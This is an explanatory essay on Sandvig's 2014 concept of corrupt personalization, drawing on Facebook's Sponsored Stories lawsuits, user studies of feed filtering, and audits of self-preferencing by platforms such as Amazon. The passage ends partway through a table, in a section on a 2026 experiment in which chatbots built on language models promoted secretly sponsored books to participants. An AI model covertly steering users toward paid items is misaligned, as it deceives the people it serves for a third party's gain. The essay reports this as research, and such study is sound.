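# Christian Sandvig's 2014 essay on corrupt personalization

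## What Sandvig argued and where the idea came from

Corrupt personalization means choosing content for a user in ways that draw their attention to interests that are not their own. The communication scholar Christian Sandvig introduced the term in *Corrupt Personalization*, a blog essay published on 26 June 2014 about the software that selects what people see on services such as Facebook, Google and Netflix. Sandvig argued that these services often chose content to suit their own commercial interests, and that this harmed their users. He adapted the name from the media law scholar C. Edwin Baker's idea of "corrupt segmentation".

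At the time, Sandvig was an associate professor of information at the University of Michigan and had a doctorate in communication from Stanford, according to his *Short Curriculum Vita* (2024). He studies systems that curate and organize culture, and he later sued the US Attorney General to protect researchers who investigate online platforms, according to his home page, *Christian Sandvig*.

### The student's question

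The essay grew out of a guest lecture to Michigan sophomores who had not yet chosen a major. Sandvig summarized the lecture in *Think About New Media Algorithmically* (2014), the first post of a series. No one has time to watch, read and hear everything available, so something has to select. Record producers and newspaper owners once did much of this. On the internet, software now does a good deal of it and can select differently for each person. One student asked what the most serious repercussions would be.

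Computer scientists call software that selects and orders items for each user, such as posts, products or videos, a recommender system. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* describes such systems as the engine of Facebook and YouTube. A very simple one might show the latest thing any friend has posted. *Bonsai* (2025), a paper on feeds that users can describe in their own words, explains that most social media platforms instead train software to estimate how likely a user is to click on, watch or comment on a post. They then rank posts mainly by those estimates. The recorded clicks, likes and viewing time are usually called engagement. Engagement matters commercially because it stands for attention, which platforms sell. Another essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute concludes that feed algorithms are therefore "good for advertisers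 first and users second".

In Sandvig's field, the standard answer to the student was the "filter bubble". According to *A Simulation Framework for Studying Recommendation-Network Co-evolution in Social Platforms* (2025), Eli Pariser popularized the phrase in 2011 to describe the worry that personalized recommendations trap people in ideological echo chambers. Sandvig thought most people would be unmoved by this worry, though he did not call it false. He mocked it in the voice of an alarmed user: "I'm getting to watch, hear, and read exactly what I want."

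Later research has not made the filter bubble look more urgent. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, ran four experiments with nearly 9,000 people on an imitation of YouTube and found limited effects, though they tested only the short term. Hartmann, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review of echo chamber research*, reviewed 129 studies and found that they differ widely in how they measure echo chambers. None of this counts for or against Sandvig, because concerns about what the filter bubble does to democracy rest on the assumption that personalization gives people what they want, which he denied.

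### The argument

Sandvig argued that companies don't necessarily want what their users want. Facebook's business, he wrote, is to produce attention for advertisers, and what produces that attention often doesn't help the user. He began with the common-sense view that the interests of companies and users must match, because people would stop using Netflix if it recommended only films they hate, or Google if it returned useless results.

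The word "often" matters because the common-sense view has some basis. In *Show and Tell* (2014), an earlier post in the series, Sandvig described asking groups of people to switch their Facebook feed between the company's ranking and a plain "most recent" order. A significant number found Facebook's ranking much more interesting, while a significant number found it worse, as Sandvig did. His argument requires only that interests diverge in some important cases, and he gave several examples from Facebook, including the reuse of people's "likes" in advertisements and a cut in the unpaid reach of organizations' posts. He also asserted that the problem exists on every widely used platform that selects content by algorithm, but the essay gives no comparable evidence for that claim.

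The definition rests on the notion of an authentic interest, one that arises from a person's values, community, work, family or way of spending time. Such an interest need not be lofty. A student may care about a tuition increase, but also about a cousin's wedding or pictures of kittens. Corrupt personalization then happens when a system steers people's attention toward what Sandvig called "interests that are not your own". Sandvig admitted that nobody can clearly define an authentic interest, and put the difficulty off. In its place he listed things that he, as a user, did or did not want:

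- He did not want anyone to resell, without his knowledge or consent, an opinion he had expressed to friends and family.
- He did not want an endorsement of one thing applied to another.
- He did not want his friends and relatives sorted by how often they mention advertisers.
- He wanted lists ordered by some measure of what is good for him, and not by what someone had paid.
- He wanted clear labels on paid content.
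- He did not want software to play down the noncommercial parts of his life or turn them to commercial use.

He drew three dangers from the list, crediting older theorists for each. One is that things that need not be commercial become so because of how the system is organized. Sandvig joked about a man who mentions a beer and a brand of trousers when announcing his engagement so that his friends will see the news. He linked this danger to the sociologist Robert Merton's "pseudo-gemeinschaft", feigned personal concern used to manipulate someone, and to the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's "colonization of the lifeworld".

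Another danger is that money stands in for quality, so those with the most to spend win out over those with the most useful information. Sandvig cited Baker's "market filter" and the "audience commodity" of Dallas Smythe, a Marxist theorist of communication. Smythe (1977), in *Communications*, argued that advertisers buy audiences of predictable size and makeup, which broadcasters and publishers produce for sale. The programs are a "free lunch" that, like the food in an old saloon, brings people in and keeps them receptive. On a social network, the free lunch consists largely of friends' posts, so users produce much of the content that attracts them.

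The remaining danger, and the most ambitious claim, is that if a system offers people things that do not match their interests often enough, they may learn to want those things and mistake the new wants for their own. Sandvig compared this to Edward Herman and Noam Chomsky's arguments about "manufacturing consent". He gave no evidence that it happens, and he cautiously wrote that people "can be taught what to want". Smythe also held that audiences learn to buy particular brands, but he warned against explaining this as manipulation, since people respond to other conditions too and sometimes do not do what advertisers want.

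Sandvig wrote that the pressure comes from the way the system makes its money, not from the technology, and that a system that served authentic interests is possible if someone pays for it. He also did not want the old gatekeepers back.

### Two wordings that come apart

The essay contains two accounts of what makes personalization corrupt. The formal definition is about where attention goes. But after each group of Facebook examples, Sandvig summed up by saying that the scheme served Facebook's goals "at your expense", which is about who gains and who loses. Both descriptions fit many cases, which is perhaps why he did not separate them.

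A recommendation can fit Sandvig's definition of corrupt personalization even if the platform doesn't profit at the user's expense. In *Think About New Media Algorithmically*, Sandvig complained that Twitter had recommended a college basketball hashtag as a trend picked for him personally, although he hates sports. The definition applies because his attention went to an interest that was not his own. But nothing suggests that Twitter profited at his expense, and the recommendation looks like a bad guess.

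In Sandvig's leading example, a woman "likes" a friend's link, and her name then appears beside an advertisement on her friends' screens. She loses control over her name, which is plainly at her expense. But Sandvig's definition covers her friends at most. It does not cover her, because she never sees the advertisement, so nobody has drawn her attention anywhere.

The essay therefore relies more on the "at your expense" wording, which is the better guide to what Sandvig was objecting to. This wording is also incomplete, because an expense is always relative to some alternative. Sandvig's alternative seems to be a ranking by "some measure of goodness for me", but he did not say how to construct one.

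### Baker's corrupt segmentation

Baker, who died in 2009, argued that advertising distorts media markets. Media firms sell content to audiences and sell those audiences to advertisers, as Jolly and Pickard explain in *Towards a Media Democracy Agenda*. The advertising money in effect subsidizes content for the affluent.

Sandvig borrowed the idea from Baker's *The Media That Citizens Need* (1998), a law review article on what different theories of democracy require of the press. Liberal pluralists, who see politics as bargaining among groups, want the media divided into segments because each group needs outlets in which to inform itself, argue and mobilize. But they have reason to object if the divisions don't follow the groups' real concerns. Baker explained this in Habermas's terms. The "lifeworld" is everyday life, where people settle things by talking to each other, and the "system"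 consists of markets and bureaucracies, which run on money and power. Baker thought modern society needs both, but that the system should serve the lifeworld. In his view, segmentation is corrupt when it reflects money or bureaucratic power "rather than the group's needs and values".

Baker illustrated the market's part in this with five imaginary women's magazines, covering upscale fashion and cosmetics, women's health, middle-class family life, progressive women's politics, and the problems of poor single mothers. He thought the fashion magazine would probably sell best in the actual world, but that the magazine for poor single mothers quite possibly would if women bought magazines after examining their own needs.

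The mechanism is advertising. Poor readers buy fewer copies, and advertisers pay little to reach people who cannot afford their goods. The political magazine's readers may have money, but they share no interest in a particular product that advertisers could sell them. Advertising revenue lets the fashion, health and family magazines cut their prices and improve their writing. Readers drift toward them, and the political magazine and the one for poor readers lose the income that paid for good writing, which drives away more readers.

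The magazines are a thought experiment, and Baker's ranking of what women would really want is a guess. He did have one real example, the *Daily Herald*, a British labor newspaper that failed for lack of advertising while it still had 4.7 million readers, nearly twice the combined readership of *The Times*, the *Financial Times* and the *Guardian*.

In a footnote, Baker added that besides assembling some groups and neglecting others, advertising creates tastes, and so creates groups that would not otherwise exist. This is much closer to Sandvig's danger of learned wants than anything about manufacturing consent, and it may be the better source for that idea.

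Sandvig explained in an addendum why he could not apply Baker's theory unchanged. The theory is about categories of people, and advertisers no longer depend on categories. A carmaker once bought access to a marketing demographic with a name like "Brite Lights, Li'l City" because its members were more likely to buy a station wagon. Now it can look for individuals who are shopping for one. Advertising is also no longer tied to content, and online advertisements are often based on a person's past behavior and unrelated to the page the person is reading.

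The shift from groups to individuals is a real departure, though Baker anticipated it in another footnote, which says that communication is also corrupted when the operators of computer systems sort and divide people to serve business or government interests. The looser link between advertising and content matters less than it seems to. It should help the political magazine, since each reader can now see a different advertisement, but it does little for the magazine for poor single mothers, whose readers still have little to spend. Sandvig's own Facebook examples also show advertisements and friends' posts mixed together in one feed, where the two are hardly separate.

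### Can anyone identify an authentic interest?

An obvious objection is that the theory depends on distinguishing a user's own interests from those that aren't hers, which nobody can do. If a user clicks on celebrity gossip every day, a critic could say that nobody is in a position to tell her the interest isn't her own.

Sandvig could have used Baker's answer, which is that people can recognize some corrupt cases without being able to recognize authentic ones. People who disagree about what justice demands can still agree that a society is unjust if it lets its members starve through no fault of their own. Similarly, they may not know exactly what consent is and still know that overt coercion rules it out. This seems right for the clear cases, but it doesn't establish how many clear cases there are.

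One way to find out is to drop authenticity and count only undisclosed payment and reuse without consent as corrupt. Sandvig's complaints about resold opinions, transferred endorsements and unlabeled advertisements still hold. His complaints about paying for rank and about sorting friends by the brands they mention hold only where the payment is hidden, so a clearly labeled paid ranking would not count as corrupt. The complaint that software plays down noncommercial life mostly fails, because a platform that shows fewer posts from a church has not necessarily taken a hidden payment or reused anyone's words.

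The danger of learned wants disappears, since stating it requires comparing the wants people have with the wants they would otherwise have had. The remaining complaint about deception is solid and fits Sandvig's closing comparison of the practice to a mugging or a confidence game, but it no longer depends on Habermas.

Even this narrow version is open to dispute. An anonymous reader of Sandvig's blog pointed out that people who post on Facebook grant it a license to use their content commercially. "Without consent" must then mean more than "without a clause in the terms of service", and Sandvig seems to have meant it that way, since he wrote "without my knowledge or consent".

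A middle course is to ask people what they want. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) had young American adults design news feeds for imagined personas around stated values, and found that ranking by stated preference could usefully complement ranking by engagement. Other researchers separate what tempts users from what serves them in the long run. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) cites a model by Anwar and Hardt in which a recommender exploits this difference by steering people to options with high engagement and low satisfaction. Stated preferences give critics something to measure, and they would restore much of what the narrow version drops. But they cannot detect learned wants, because a person who has learned to want something will say that she wants it.

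### Why don't users leave?

Two readers returned to the common-sense premise, objecting that users could leave Facebook. The same anonymous reader told Sandvig that he could stop using it, and that his family could keep blogs and follow one another's through a feed reader. On the Social Media Collective blog, which also carried the essay, a reader named Hagit predicted that people would go elsewhere once the feed became irrelevant. Sandvig replied that any new platform "will also face the same incentives to monetize our attention". His reply is strong for rivals funded by advertising but weaker for one that users pay for, and he had himself said that a better system was possible with other funding.

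Felix Stalder, who passed the essay on to the nettime mailing list, observed in *Corrupt Personalization* (2014) that many people dislike Facebook but stay because they fear missing something, which he called "structural network power in action". Josh Rehman, another reader of Sandvig's blog, said that Facebook had become a proxy for many of his relationships and that he could not ask everyone he knew to start emailing him their news.

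An invented example shows how the two replies work. Suppose a platform ranks posts by the formula

score = (1 − w) × user value + w × revenue

where w, between 0 and 1, is the weight the platform gives to its own income. A friend's post has a user value of 0.9 and brings in nothing. A sponsored post has a user value of 0.6 and brings in 0.8. At w = 0.2 the friend's post wins, by 0.72 to 0.64. At w = 0.3 the sponsored post wins, by 0.66 to 0.63. The order flips where 0.9(1 − w) equals 0.6(1 − w) + 0.8w, which is at w = 0.3/1.1, or about 0.27.

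Past that point the user gets 0.6 when she could have had 0.9, a loss of 0.3. If she would lose 0.4 in contact with friends by leaving, she stays even if a rival service would put the friend's post on top, which is Stalder's point. Sandvig's point is that if every rival uses a similar w, she gains nothing by leaving, even if she would keep all her contact with friends.

The objection has some merit, because the platform would lose her to a better rival if it gave her less than 0.5. But the threat of exit guarantees her only 0.5, well short of the 0.9 that was available. The ranking also works at her expense even though the sponsored post is worth 0.6 to her and may interest her quite a bit.

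## The Facebook practices behind the argument

Users can restrain a platform by threatening to leave only if they notice what it does, and Sandvig thought Facebook had mostly hidden the practices he complained about. He had seen some of them on his own screen, took others from press reports, and guessed at one. Court papers and Facebook's notices to advertisers confirm much of what he wrote, though one of his points was out of date and he could not prove another.

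### "Likes" as endorsements

On the morning he wrote the essay, Sandvig found a "suggested" post in his feed advertising World Cup coverage on Facebook itself, with a note that eleven of his friends liked Facebook. He knew these people and doubted they had gone to the company's own page and clicked "like".

Sandvig took his more alarming examples from other writers. Craig Condon had described how one "like" counted as approval of everything the same source later published. Someone who once liked a fashion item from *Vice* could appear three years later to endorse an article about pornography. According to the website ReadWriteWeb, liking a comment on a shared link counted as liking whatever the link led to. A person who liked a friend's comment that the McLobster was a disgusting idea might then appear in an advertisement as someone who likes McDonald's. Sandvig called such cases "exceptional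 fiascoes" and noted that Facebook by then let users opt out of both features.

Facebook confirmed the broad practice in court. In January 2011 the company began selling an advertising format called Sponsored Stories. Facebook's appeal brief of 30 May 2014 explains the format with an imaginary user, Frank Foe, who likes Mitt Romney's page. Foe's friends may see a line in their feeds saying so. If the campaign pays, Facebook may show them the same line again, marked "Sponsored". The brief gives likes, check-ins and comments on an organization's page as examples of what advertisers could sponsor. The list is not exhaustive, so it neither confirms nor rules out ReadWriteWeb's claim about liked comments.

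Facebook's defense was that it only repeated to a user's friends what she had already told them. This fairly answers a complaint about privacy, but Sandvig objected to Facebook reselling what users said. Someone who recommends a restaurant to her friends has not agreed to let the restaurant pay to have the recommendation repeated. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Facebook "Sponsored Stories" Publicity Rights Lawsuit Survives Motion to Dismiss*, had already objected that Facebook presented an ambiguous click to friends as a seeming endorsement, which benefited the advertiser and Facebook. The defense also fails for the *Vice* example, where the friends see an endorsement the user never made.

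### What the courts decided

Users sued Facebook in California in March 2011. The court rejected the first proposed settlement, which gave users no money. In August 2013 Judge Richard Seeborg approved a second one (*Fraley et al v. Facebook, Inc*, 2013), covering about 150 million people whose names or likenesses Facebook had allegedly used. The company paid $20 million into a fund, from which each person who filed a claim would get $15. It also agreed to let users see which of their actions had appeared in Sponsored Stories and to give them more control over future ones.

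Seeborg doubted that the users could have won much more at trial. He found it "far from clear" that they could have shown any meaningful harm, and thought they would struggle to prove they had not consented. But he was judging whether the settlement was fair, and he described the users' theories as largely untested. An appeals court upheld the settlement over one judge's dissent, according to *Court Upholds Facebook Settlement, Allows Continued Use of Kids' Images in Ads* (2016) by EPIC, a privacy organization that had urged the court to overturn it. The case therefore did not decide whether Sponsored Stories broke the law.

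In June 2022 the Supreme Court of British Columbia did decide that question, holding Facebook liable under the privacy statutes of four provinces in a class action brought by Deborah Douez. According to Torys' *Facebook found liable for using personal information without consent* (2022), the court found that users had given neither express nor implied consent. A reasonable reader of Facebook's terms would have wrongly thought that she could control whether advertisers used her name and picture.

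The ruling also supports Sandvig's claim that users could not see the advertisements made from their likes. The Georgia Straight's *B.C. judge rules against Facebook on common issues* quotes the judge, Nitya Iyer, as finding that Facebook did not tell users before or after it featured them. It showed the Sponsored Story to their friends but not on their own homepages. Iyer also found that deleting a like did not remove the Sponsored Story. In its American brief, Facebook argued that users could always keep their likes out of these advertisements by changing their privacy settings or unliking a page. Unliking may have prevented later stories, but users who didn't know about the first one had no reason to try it.

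The two cases came out differently largely because the legal tests differed. Under British Columbia's Privacy Act, using someone's name in advertising without consent is a legal wrong even if that person suffers no damage, as Stikeman Elliott's *Advertisers Bear Burden Of Proving Individuals' Consent To Appear In Ads* (2022) explains. The court also required Facebook to prove consent, whereas the California users would have had to prove they had not consented. The Canadian ruling is therefore good evidence for Sandvig's complaint about consent, but it does not show how much anyone lost. The parties later settled for C$51 million without an admission of liability, and the court approved the settlement on 20 March 2024, according to MNP's *Facebook Class Action Settlement*.

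### What was still running in June 2014

Facebook had stopped selling Sponsored Stories eleven weeks before the essay appeared. Under its developer notice of 9 April 2014, advertisers could no longer create them, and those built on links to outside websites or on activity in apps stopped running. Existing stories about page likes and page posts continued. But Facebook was already adding friends' likes and comments automatically to ordinary advertisements for pages and their posts, so the practice continued after the product was closed.

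The practice was growing. On 11 June, two weeks before the essay, Facebook's Calvin Grunewald (2014) announced in *Platform Updates* that advertisements for apps would also show when a friend liked the page behind them. In a developer notice of 2 July 2014, Facebook gave advertisers the reason, citing earlier research which found that people were 50 percent more likely to recall advertisements with this "social context", which could also produce 35 percent better online sales. Sandvig had supposed that Facebook thought the extra advertising business was worth the risk of annoying people, and these figures make that easy to believe.

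These advertisements are harder to defend as mere repetition of what a user did. A Sponsored Story showed friends the like itself, but an app advertisement attaches the like to a message that the advertiser wrote, so a woman who likes a game company's page may seem to recommend a game she has never played. Sandvig objected to this kind of transferred endorsement. Neither court ruled on it. The California settlement released only claims about Sponsored Stories, and the Canadian class period ended on 30 May 2014.

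### Unpaid posts from organizations

Organic content is content that a platform distributes without being paid. The term covers a church's supper notice and, as Sandvig pointed out, a Nike update that any sensible person would call an advertisement. He wrote that people who liked an organization's page used to see its updates, but in January 2014 Facebook changed its algorithm and stopped showing text updates widely. He added that Facebook openly told organizations to buy advertising instead of counting on free distribution.

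His own evidence was statistics for one page he managed, which cannot show how far reach fell in general. He expected the change to affect Nike, Greenpeace, a local business and a small congregation very differently. This seems likely, since a congregation has little money for advertising, but he had no figures to support it.

A more innocent explanation is that feeds were crowded. Facebook told the appeals court that users typically see only some of what their friends share, depending on how often they check their feeds and how often their friends and the pages they like post. If everyone posts more, each post is less likely to be seen.

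Crowding explains why some posts must drop out of a user's feed, and commercial pressure may help explain which ones do. Suppose a user has time for 100 posts and 300 are waiting. She will miss 200 whatever Facebook's motives are, but Facebook's software decides which 200. If ten of the 100 places are for sale, Facebook gains when a church cannot get one of the other 90 for free.

A later change gives some support to Sandvig's suspicion. In November 2014 Facebook announced that it would show fewer promotional posts from pages, because users had asked for less promotional content. The cut did not apply to paid advertisements, according to Fortune's *Facebook will remove overly promotional posts from news feed* (2014). It covered posts that reused the exact content of an advertisement. Users' dislike of promotion cannot explain why Facebook would show a text less often as an unpaid post but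 keep showing the same text as a paid advertisement.

Still, the November rules targeted sales pitches and sweepstakes, and Facebook said they would not noticeably affect most pages. A post about a church supper was probably unaffected. A cut in reach can also help readers, such as someone who liked Nike's page years ago and is tired of its posts, though it hurts someone who misses a notice from her congregation.

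### The pen

A few months before the essay, Sandvig shared a link to joke reviews on Amazon of a Bic pen designed for women. Looking over a friend's shoulder, he noticed his post was still at the top of the friend's feed. It once stayed there for 14 days, and other friends told him they had seen the same thing. He inferred that Facebook had turned the post into an advertisement, perhaps because its software had classified him as promoting Amazon, but he wrote that he was not sure. He said Facebook marked such posts "Sponsored" in faint gray type, but he did not say he had seen the label on this one.

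The inference is plausible. Facebook sold a type of Sponsored Story based on links to outside websites, and Adweek's *Social Media Newsfeed* illustrates it with Amazon sponsoring a user's post that linked to a product page, which is almost exactly Sandvig's situation. Facebook also confirmed in its brief that companies could pay to make a user's own activity more likely to appear on her friends' homepages. But there is no evidence that Amazon paid for this post. A funny post that attracts comments might stay near the top without payment, though 14 days would be a long time.

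Sandvig believed that the engagement announcement in his joke would get a boost on "the current Facebook platform" if it included links. This was probably no longer true by June, because stories based on outside links had stopped running in April.

### Did users know?

Sandvig worked with Eslami, Rickman and other colleagues on *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, a 2015 paper on what users understood about their feeds. The researchers interviewed 40 Facebook users from in and around Champaign, Illinois, chosen to roughly match the American population in age, gender, race and socioeconomic status. They asked, among other things, whether a public post by an imaginary friend named Sarah would appear in the participant's feed.

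Twenty-five of the 40 participants did not know that Facebook filtered the feed. They thought that every post reached them and that they missed some by scrolling too fast or visiting too rarely. The researchers then used a program called FeedVis to show each participant up to a week of friends' posts, with the ones Facebook had left out beside the ones it had shown. Many of the 25 were very surprised. Some had assumed that friends whose posts they didn't see had stopped posting or had never felt close to them, when Facebook had hidden the posts. Nineteen of the 40 were dissatisfied or even angry, and many wanted to see more posts from their families.

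The anger often faded, and by the end 21 participants had come to appreciate the filtering, since many hidden posts were birthday wishes and exchanges between other people. When the researchers let participants rearrange the results, they moved 43 percent of their friends between the "rarely", "sometimes" and "mostly" shown groups, but only 17 percent of a sample of posts between "shown" and "hidden". Of the 30 who answered a follow-up two to six months later, 24 were at least as satisfied with the feed as before, and six were less satisfied. One participant had stopped using Facebook because she felt lied to.

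The study supports the idea that many users did not understand what shaped their feeds, though the sample was small and local, and about half came from a university. It did not ask whether people knew that their likes appeared in advertisements, and the Canadian findings are better evidence of that. The study also suggests that organizations knew more about the filtering than Sandvig implied. All seven participants who managed a page or group knew about it, because Facebook gave them figures on how many people each post reached.

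The participants mostly approved of Facebook's filter once they saw what it hid, which may make it harder to argue, as Sandvig does, that the filter works at their expense. But they could approve of it and still be missing a better feed, because FeedVis compared Facebook's selection with no selection, not with the selection for the user's good that Sandvig wanted.

Eslami and colleagues also mention teenagers who added product names to their posts because they believed Facebook ranked such posts higher. Whether or not it worked, this practice was a real counterpart to Sandvig's joke about brand names.

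### How common, and how harmful?

Sandvig's examples, a handful of screenshots, show that certain practices existed but not how often they occurred. The lawsuits give some idea of the scale of Sponsored Stories, for which Facebook charged advertisers nearly $234 million between January 2011 and August 2012, according to court filings reported by Dawn. A more exact count is no longer possible because the records linking users to particular advertisements no longer exist, according to the Canadian settlement's administrator in MNP's *Facebook Sponsored Stories*. The settlement instead presumes that Facebook featured anyone in the four provinces who used their real name or an identifiable picture, which may be about 4.3 million people.

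The effect on users is even harder to establish. Seeborg noted that, in the users' best case, Facebook's profit from the alleged misuse was about $73 million, less than a dollar for each member of the class. But that figure measures Facebook's gain rather than users' losses. A user who lost some credibility with her friends, or bought something because a friend seemed to recommend it, may have lost more than her share of that profit, or nothing. Her use of a free service also has to be weighed against any loss. Providing that service cost Facebook more than $5 billion in 2013, and advertising largely paid for it. To measure the net effect, researchers would have to compare her feed with one that left out the paid endorsements, and no collection of cases contains that comparison.

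## Tests of whether recommendations favour the platform over the user

Five weeks before the essay appeared, Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) proposed in *Auditing Algorithms* to get beyond individual cases by adapting the audit study, which US government economists developed in the 1970s to detect racial discrimination in housing. In one common version, researchers send employers equivalent résumés under names such as Emily and Lakisha and compare the replies. An algorithm audit varies or samples a platform's inputs and records its outputs. One question the paper listed for such audits was whether the money a platform makes from some content influences what it recommends.

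### An airline that ranked its own flights first

The paper opens with SABRE, a flight booking system that American Airlines developed with IBM and launched in 1960. By the mid-1970s, travel agents across the US could use it to book seats on most airlines. Employees at American learned that people tended to choose the first flight on the screen even if it was not the best one for them, so they picked ranking criteria that favoured American's flights. They called this "screen science". Travel agents and competitors noticed that the top result was often an American flight that was much longer and more expensive than the alternatives.

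American's president, Robert Crandall, defended the practice before Congress, calling the preferential display of American's flights "the competitive raison d'etre for having created" the system. In 1984 the Civil Aeronautics Board required booking system operators to tell anyone who asked which criteria they used to rank flights and how much weight each one had. The paper cites the rule as 15 CFR 255.4, but federal aviation rules are in Title 14. The Department of Transportation let the rule expire in 2004.

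Sandvig and colleagues also considered the objection that users would abandon an algorithm that served them badly. They agreed that users probably would, but pointed out that an algorithm can satisfy both its users and its owner. In 2010 the researcher Edelman found what looked like fixed rules that put Google's own services at the top of some search results. Google Health always came first in Edelman's searches for health terms. Someone looking up a worrying symptom might have been just as happy with Google Health as with the Mayo Clinic, so Sandvig and colleagues concluded that the practice harmed Google's competitors but didn't directly harm its users. Google changed the ranking after some publicity, but regulators still object to how it presents results. According to Copenhagen Economics' *Playing Favourites?* (2026), the European Commission recently fined Google over aspects of its search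 page's design.

The Google Health example fits poorly with Sandvig's complaint about schemes that work "at your expense". If a ranking can favor its owner without harming the user, a test has to show harm as well as favoritism. This was easy with SABRE, since anyone can compare two flights by price and duration, but it is much harder with posts, films or batteries.

### Favoritism or a bad guess?

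Favouritism is hard to establish because a user who gets a poor recommendation, such as Sandvig's unwanted basketball hashtag, can't tell whether someone paid for it or the software made an error. *Detecting Sponsored Recommendations* (Krishnasamy, Sen and colleagues, 2015) showed that a group of users can sometimes tell when a single user can't. Errors should be scattered across many items, because they depend on what the software has got wrong about each person, while disguised advertisements repeatedly promote the same few items.

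Their method relies only on users' reports of whether each recommendation satisfied them. It counts the dissatisfied users for each item, adds up the largest counts, and classifies the system as biased if the total passes a threshold. The researchers proved that this works with high probability if enough users take part, and tested it in simulations. But it cannot detect advertisements that satisfy the people who see them, so it would have missed Google Health.

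### Amazon's own brands

Amazon is a good place to test Sandvig's claim that corrupt personalization extends beyond Facebook, because it ranks other companies' products alongside its own, which it sells under brands such as Amazon Basics. Ranking its own products higher because they are its own, known as self-preferencing, would be a modern version of screen science. This is hard to detect because Amazon's products might deserve their high ranks for being cheap or good.

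Tests usually compare similar products. Waldfogel (2024), in *Amazon Self-preferencing in the Shadow of the Digital Markets Act*, ran 100 common searches every week on 22 national Amazon sites between June 2023 and March 2024, and collected more than 8 million results. Amazon's brands ranked 24 places higher than their price, ratings and a few other features predicted. This advantage was large compared with those of 142 other brands. But Kleenex and Duracell, which Amazon does not own, also ranked much higher than predicted. Shoppers may like some brands for reasons that are not in the data.

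Waldfogel's revised paper, *Amazon self-preferencing in the face of heightened antitrust scrutiny* (2024), avoids this problem by looking at changes over time. In October 2023 the ranking advantage of Amazon's brands fell from about 30 places to about 20, while the ranks of other major brands hardly moved. Amazon's products are unlikely to have become that much less appealing in one month, so Amazon almost certainly changed how it treated them. About three quarters of the effect came from a change in which Amazon products appeared in the first three pages of results.

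The change followed two events in September, when the European Union brought Amazon under a law against self-preferencing and the US Federal Trade Commission sued it. The rankings also changed outside Europe and the US, so it is unclear from the timing which event mattered, if either did. In March 2024 Amazon reported that its rankings were neutral. Waldfogel argues that if they were, they had not been neutral before the change. He also accepts that the original rankings might have been right and the change might have made shoppers worse off.

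Jürgensmeier and Skiera (2023), in *Measuring Self-Preferencing on Digital Platforms*, reached the opposite result in Europe. They compared how prominently the same product appeared when Amazon was the default seller and when an outside merchant was, so product quality could not explain any difference. In eight samples from Germany, France and the UK, they found an advantage for Amazon in only one, French bestsellers, which were 4.9 percent more visible when Amazon was the seller. They also found that Amazon Basics products were 46 to 50 percent less visible than close competitors.

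This is good evidence against a general bias in Amazon's unpaid results, but it has two limitations. The researchers adjusted for sales rank, which partly depends on a product's earlier prominence, so the adjustment may have removed some of the favouritism they were looking for. They also left out sponsored results. *Antitrust, Amazon, and Algorithmic Auditing* (2024) found that Amazon's private-label products received an average of 520 recommendations in sponsored slots and 46 in unpaid ones. Only 17 of the 5,352 products in the sample were private-label, but the difference suggests that an audit of unpaid results could miss much of the promotion.

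Some of a platform's advantages for its own products would look like quality in any audit. Garcia Pires, Mardan and Tremblay (2025) point out in *Recommender Systems and Competitive Harm* that a platform knows its own ranking rules and can give its products complete, well-structured descriptions, which raises their visibility without any manipulation.

Jürgensmeier and Skiera also surveyed consumers. The great majority already believed that Amazon favored its own products, but most said they wouldn't buy less from it if this were proven.

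### Are shoppers worse off?

In the newest Amazon study, *Vertical Integration and Consumer Choice* (2025), Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay tried to measure the loss to shoppers. They recruited frequent Amazon shoppers in the US to install a browser extension that hid Amazon's brands from one group, hid random products from another and left a third group's pages unchanged. The 1,579 participants who completed the shopping tasks chose products in categories such as batteries and socks. To give the choices real consequences, the researchers bought every third participant one of the products they had chosen.

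People who could not see Amazon's brands spent no more time searching and chose products with similar prices and star ratings but fewer reviews. The researchers used all participants' choices to build a model of demand. They estimated that removing Amazon's brands would lower consumer surplus, the value shoppers get beyond what they pay, by 5.4 percent, or 17 cents per search.

Amazon's brands ranked about six places above products that looked similar to shoppers, and still about five places too high after the researchers allowed for the extra appeal that their model detected. This looks like self-preferencing, but moving the brands down six places in the model reduced consumer surplus by 0.3 percent, about a cent per search, because some shoppers particularly like Amazon's brands and want to see them near the top. The researchers collected most of the shopping data before Amazon changed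 its rankings in October 2023.

The result depends on assumptions about how sensitive shoppers are to prices, and it covers only the short run. (Fradkin joined Amazon in August 2025, after the team had completed the research.) For Sandvig's purposes, the main limitation is that the researchers moved Amazon's brands down for everyone, including the people who like them. Sandvig wanted a ranking that was good for each user, which would put Amazon's batteries high for those people and lower for others. The study shows that moving the brands down for everyone would not help shoppers, but not that Amazon's ranking is close to the best one for them.

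### Profit against surplus in a film service

A trial on a telecommunications company's video-on-demand service provides a comparison with a better ranking. In *Welfare Properties of Profit Maximizing Recommender Systems*, Zhang, Ferreira and colleagues (2021) randomly varied the price and screen position of each recommended film for more than 600,000 households over half a year. Neither price nor position therefore depended on how good the film was. Viewers were less sensitive to price when a film appeared toward the left of the screen, where they looked first.

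A company can exploit this when it sets prices. Under the kind of demand curve the paper assumes, the most profitable price is 1.5 times the cost if a 1 percent price rise loses 3 percent of sales, and twice the cost if it loses only 2 percent. The company therefore has a reason to give the best position to the film that would earn the most extra profit there, even if promoting a different film would help viewers more.

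The researchers used the measured responses to simulate several recommender systems. The one that maximized profit gave viewers 8.44 percent less consumer surplus than the one that maximized their surplus. For some sets of films, the loss reached 28.7 percent. No household used either system, so these figures depend on the accuracy of the simulation, but the simulation used responses from a real experiment.

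This is the best support in these studies for Sandvig's claim that serving the company can leave the user worse off. But how much worse off depends heavily on the alternative, since the profit-maximizing system served viewers no worse than several recommender systems in common use.

### Chatbots with something to sell

In the Amazon audits, researchers have to work out whether a promoted product deserved its place. Experimenters can avoid this problem by randomly choosing which products to promote. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to each choose a book to receive from a real Kindle catalog. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading language models.

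Participants choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20 percent of the time. The detection score in the table is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
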